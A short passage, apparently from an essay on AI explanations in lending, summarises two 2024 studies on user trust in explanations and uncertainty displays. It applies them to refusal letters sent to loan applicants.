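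In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were fairly confident in correct outputs with or without an explanation. When the model was wrong, they tended to be more confident the more explanation they saw. A more detailed refusal letter could therefore make it harder for an applicant to question a mistaken refusal.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI tool that presented its estimates in different ways. The researchers expected ranges to reduce trust and reliance, but different ways of showing uncertainty had different effects. The study was about estimates rather than explanations, but it suggests that a lender can't assume a range will make people appropriately cautious. Before sending such letters, a lender could test whether readers can tell which factors the deployed model used, which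 of their records to check, and which statements are about other models.
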